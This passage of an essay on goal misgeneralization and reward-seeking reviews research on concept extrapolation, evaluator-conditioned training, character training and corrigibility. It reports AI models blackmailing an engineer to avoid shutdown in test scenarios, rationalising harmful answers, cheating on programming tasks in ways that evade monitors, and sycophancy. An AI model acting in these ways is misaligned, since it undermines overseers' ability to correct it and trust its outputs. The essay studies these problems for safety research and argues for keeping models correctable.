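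That last result depended on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. Developers usually don't have such a program and have to estimate that score from the best result so far. In the key maze, the advanced method did worse than random selection when it relied on this estimate. Agents rarely did well in the conflict cases by luck, so the estimate made those cases seem to offer little room for improvement. The search also can't find conflict cases that never occur, unless its changes to the mazes can create them.

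The method assumes that the reward is right in the conflict cases. If a coding model's tests are flawed, an honest program may fail where an exploit would pass. The honest model would then have high regret by the measured score, and the search would give it more practice on those tasks until it learned the exploit. Developers could still use the search to find suspicious tasks, but they would need to check the scoring before training on them.

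### Asking which goal was meant

Developers can also use conflict cases without scoring them. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that learned the old definition of death, that the heart has stopped. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons. A better system would notice that a stopped heart no longer means permanent death, work out what its goal might mean now, and ask someone.

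Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned his example of faces with "happy" or "sad" written on them into a test. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression. A second, unlabelled set includes some pictures where the two conflict. The system has to produce two classifiers, one that sorts by expression and one that sorts by text. A person can then say which was intended.

Like the mismatched digits in Armstrong's other example, the unlabelled pictures show the system which features can occur separately, but not which feature matters. According to *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the company's method scored 92.5% when a tenth of the unlabelled pictures were conflict cases. A mostly random method can score 75%. One reader objected that this is a test of clustering and does not require any general ability to extend a goal to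 new situations. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and build both classifiers from the groups.

Aligned AI also tried the approach on the platform game where agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. *CoinRun* reports that Aligned AI's agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without reward. The agent produced two candidate goals from the images, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them from one picture of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no person choosing between them, got it in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

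This approach gives the system a separate representation of each candidate, much as the pictures of boxes and dots did for children. It also avoids relying on the reward when the candidates conflict. A coding model could show its developers one program that works and another that merely passes the tests, and ask which they want.

The person answering has to be able to tell the candidates apart, though. If one candidate is "whatever my overseer will approve of", its best example will be something the overseer approves of, so it may look just like an example of the intended goal. Pursuing an average of the candidates is not always a safe fallback either. Armstrong told Filan that cautious combinations work poorly when the candidates are direct opposites.

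### Telling the model how its evaluator errs

Developers who know that their feedback is flawed can tell the model about the flaws during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator, such as how biased or how easily persuaded it is. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The hope is that the model has learned how its behaviour should vary with the evaluator, and can extend the pattern to this better one. Unlike inoculation prompting, which aims to confine a bad behaviour to the training prompt, this method is meant to teach the model something useful from the flawed feedback.

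In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model on political articles with a strong or moderate slant to the left or right. Each prompt named the slant. When they then told the model that its evaluator was unbiased, a label it had not seen in training, it treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of tests. Models trained on the same articles with no labels, or with shuffled labels, did so in only about half of tests. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the biased articles.

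The other experiment concerned sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. A model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. If the user claimed, for example, that 3 + 4 = 8, the model received a reward of 1 for disagreeing and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and measured how suggestible the evaluator was. The prompt included the evaluator's suggestibility, which was set at test time to 0%, lower than any value in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

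The results varied a lot around the average, and three of the nine training runs failed to make the model less sycophantic. The task was also fairly easy. Whenever $s$ was below 1, honesty already earned more reward than agreement, so the 0% label extended a pattern that the reward had correctly reinforced. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every evaluator in training preferred the wrong answer.

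A more basic concern is that this method teaches a model to adjust its behaviour to its evaluator, which is very close to how OpenAI defines reward-seeking. When the researchers changed the label to make the evaluator seem more suggestible, the model accepted more wrong answers. It had learned to distinguish correct answers from rewarded ones, but it still chose between them based on the evaluator. A more capable model might notice that its real evaluator was careless, regardless of the label.

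### Limiting what reward can change

If reward would eventually give a model the wrong values, developers could stop it from changing those values after some point. Byrnes considers several ways of doing this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. His hypothetical brain-like system learns facts and desires through separate processes. It must keep learning facts to stay useful, but developers could limit the process that shapes its desires.

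Just stopping the second process early would probably not work, because the system may learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the system to think about what another person believes, and getting caught has a more visible result because the person gets annoyed. Even in the two-weight example, stopping early would have left a blend rather than the intended value.

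Developers could instead choose which desires to protect. They might find the system's concept of human flourishing, attach a very strong desire to it, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes has proposed a plan like this but has become more pessimistic about it.

He also takes human compassion as a model. On his account, people learn to recognise what others feel mainly from those who are physically present. They still use what they have learned when those people are absent, but their experiences during the absence don't retrain it. This would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though they could get away with it. A developer might imitate this by letting reward change a model's honesty only on tasks where lies are easy to detect. This would be hard with current language models, which have no separate store of desires for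 developers to protect.

Protecting a concept also doesn't settle how it applies to new situations. Byrnes points out that when people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own feelings about it. An AI without those feelings has only the concept, and the concept's associations may change as the AI learns more. A reader replied that Claude already reasons well about fairly unusual cases, using moral intuitions from human text and later training. The reader also argued that human instincts are not so reliable, since for most of history people saw slaves suffer and did not object. Byrnes answers examples like Claude's by noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may be less new to a language model than it seems.

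### Teaching the reasons

A model that understands why an action is wrong might recognise the same wrong in a new form. Anthropic tested this after finding that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did harmful things in invented scenarios. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, began by training the model on similar scenarios in which an assistant did nothing wrong. This helped only a little. They then used responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice. Finally they tried something quite different, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These are the average rates of harmful action across three kinds of scenario:

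| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant avoids the harmful action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant also reasons about ethics | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting because it never put the assistant in a situation like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have), the rate rose back to 19%.

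Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers think Claude had been falling back on how fiction portrays AIs. In one scenario, it behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

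Developers can also start teaching the desired character earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that read examples of it from the beginning of training. These models followed their constitution better and ranked values differently in dilemmas. If an early value can block a later one, as red blocked the cross in the maze experiments, starting this early might make reward less likely to become the goal. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that directly rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved behaviour well beyond the areas covered in training.

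None of these results shows what happens when reward later favours the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where hacking is rewarded. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so a model can apparently learn the intended character without fully adopting it.

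### When reward contradicts the lesson

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this directly. They taught OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, it earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

After 60 steps of this training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82%. Models that had learned the constitution reached only 60% by then, but they caught up with the original model by 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. The rule about harm did not cause the delay either, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was just as slow.

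In 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reward training. One model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The models could still represent the rule and recognise that it might apply to the request, but reward training had taught them to find reasons why it did not.

The effects of character training lasted best where the new reward did not directly oppose them. After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on the harmless text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. They did learn to cheat on programming tasks, and on one set of tasks automatic monitors caught fewer of their cheats.

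Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here, which seems to contradict Anthropic's results. But this constitution gave an odd reason for avoiding harm, which was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That doesn't explain what is bad about harm, and a model could easily conclude that one secret answer would not damage America's lead. The Anthropic study used reasoning about the people and principles in each case. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one small model, once for each constitution, and used a deliberately artificial reward. Their experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn the rules and still be trained out of following them, but weaker evidence about whether good reasons help.

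### Could a reward-seeker pass all these lessons?

Even if the reward is correct in every conflict case, the model might learn to predict its grader. Suppose developers add programming tasks where a tempting shortcut doesn't produce working code, and the grader rewards only working code. A model that cares about working code will write it, and so will a model that only wants a high score. The new tasks discourage the shortcut but don't favour one motive over the other.

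Wider training could even strengthen reward-seeking. For example, a habit of taking shortcuts might have 70% of the influence over a model's choices, care for good work 20%, and interest in the grader 10%. If the new tasks eliminate the habit and leave the other two in proportion, their shares rise to about 67% and 33%. The model then behaves better on every task, but its interest in the grader has more influence than before.

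The regret theorem does not rule this out. An agent that always maximised its reward would have no regret in any situation, so it would satisfy the theorem. The theorem only guarantees what an agent does where the reward is correct, not what it would do if a grader made a mistake or nobody was grading.

Developers could try rewarding a model for ignoring its grader. For example, they might tell it that the grader rewards a quick fix, and then reward the proper repair. But the reward still comes from a grader, and a sufficiently capable model could learn that the real grader rewards ignoring the one described in the prompt.

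One reply to this objection is that following the grader earns more reward than doing good work only where the grader makes mistakes. Another is Turner's argument that reward need not become a model's goal at all. Neither reply is very reassuring when graders often make mistakes that a model can recognise.

Another approach is to assume that some reward-seeking will develop and try to make it harmless. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* compares the pressure from a flawed reward to water that would otherwise overflow a dam. Before reward training begins, developers would give the model a relatively harmless motive for scoring well. When the model later exploits a flawed test, training might strengthen that motive rather than a more dangerous one.

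Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that if a model wants a high score and doesn't much care how it gets one, developers could easily give it one. The paper argues that the model's better motives would then have relatively more influence, which could help on important work that is hard to check. This depends on the desire for reward being easy to satisfy. A model that always wanted a higher score, or wanted to protect its score from future changes, would be harder to satisfy.

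Redwood Research also argues that reward-seekers are safer than models that scheme for long-term power. Each copy may care only about the score for its own current task, so the copies have less reason to cooperate against their developers. But it expects very capable reward-seekers to pose an enormous risk of loss of control, so containing them would only give developers time to find a way to avoid them.

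### Should a model's idea of good be independent of correction?

If a model's concept of the good includes whatever its overseers approve of, it has not fully separated what is good from what is rewarded. A mistaken value would be very hard to fix in a model that keeps its values even when its overseers try to change them, though developers who want full separation might seem to want such a model.

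The case for independence is that overseers may write flawed tests, and that someone may steal the model and train it to do harm. The models that learned to answer harmful requests would have been safer if they had resisted the new reward. A system with good values could avoid experiences that would corrupt them, as people avoid addictive drugs. Its overseers' approval would still be evidence about what is good, but would not make something good.

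The case against encouraging a model to protect its values is that nobody can yet confirm that those values are right. If the agent that learned to run to the right had been able to protect its goal, its trainers could not have taught it to get the coin by moving the coin in a few levels. Byrnes argues more generally that whether it helps for a system to block changes to its desires depends on whether those desires are good. He also thinks that capable systems with long-term goals will strongly tend to block such changes by default, just as someone who wants to prevent a nuclear war would not take a drug that made them stop caring about it. Developers who want a correctable model may therefore have to work against this tendency.

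Armstrong's view lies between the two. A system that already knew people's true values could work out when to trust their feedback by checking whether it agreed with those values. But he does not want a system to reason this way from the start, because it would then be judging its overseers by values that might be wrong. He thinks it should learn in a way that would make sense in hindsight to a system that had the right values all along.

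Much of the disagreement becomes easier to manage if independent judgment is kept separate from resistance to correction. A model could believe that its overseers are making a mistake, tell them so, refuse to take part in something harmful, and still let them retrain it or shut it down. In the Anthropic experiments, the best training examples came from a roughly similar instruction, under which the assistant was to argue openly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. After training on ethical advice, one model considered blackmailing the engineer, concluded that this would be wrong, and accepted being shut down. Its moral judgment supported correction, but a model with different moral views might have concluded that it had to survive.

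The drawback of this compromise is that malicious overseers could also retrain a model that accepts correction. How much this matters depends on whether developers are more likely to lose control of who trains the model or to give it the wrong values. As long as they cannot reliably check its values, the risk of wrong values seems a good reason to keep it correctable. Developers could give the model more independence if it later proved trustworthy, but making an independent model correctable would be much harder.

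Correctability is also a value that training has to instil, and it can go wrong in the same ways as honesty or helpfulness. Armstrong describes it as an extension of the idea of a well-intentioned assistant, which is clear enough for a human assistant but less so for a system more capable than the people it serves. A model might also learn to accept correction only when someone is watching. To test for this, developers would need cases where the model could easily resist correction and believed that nobody would notice.
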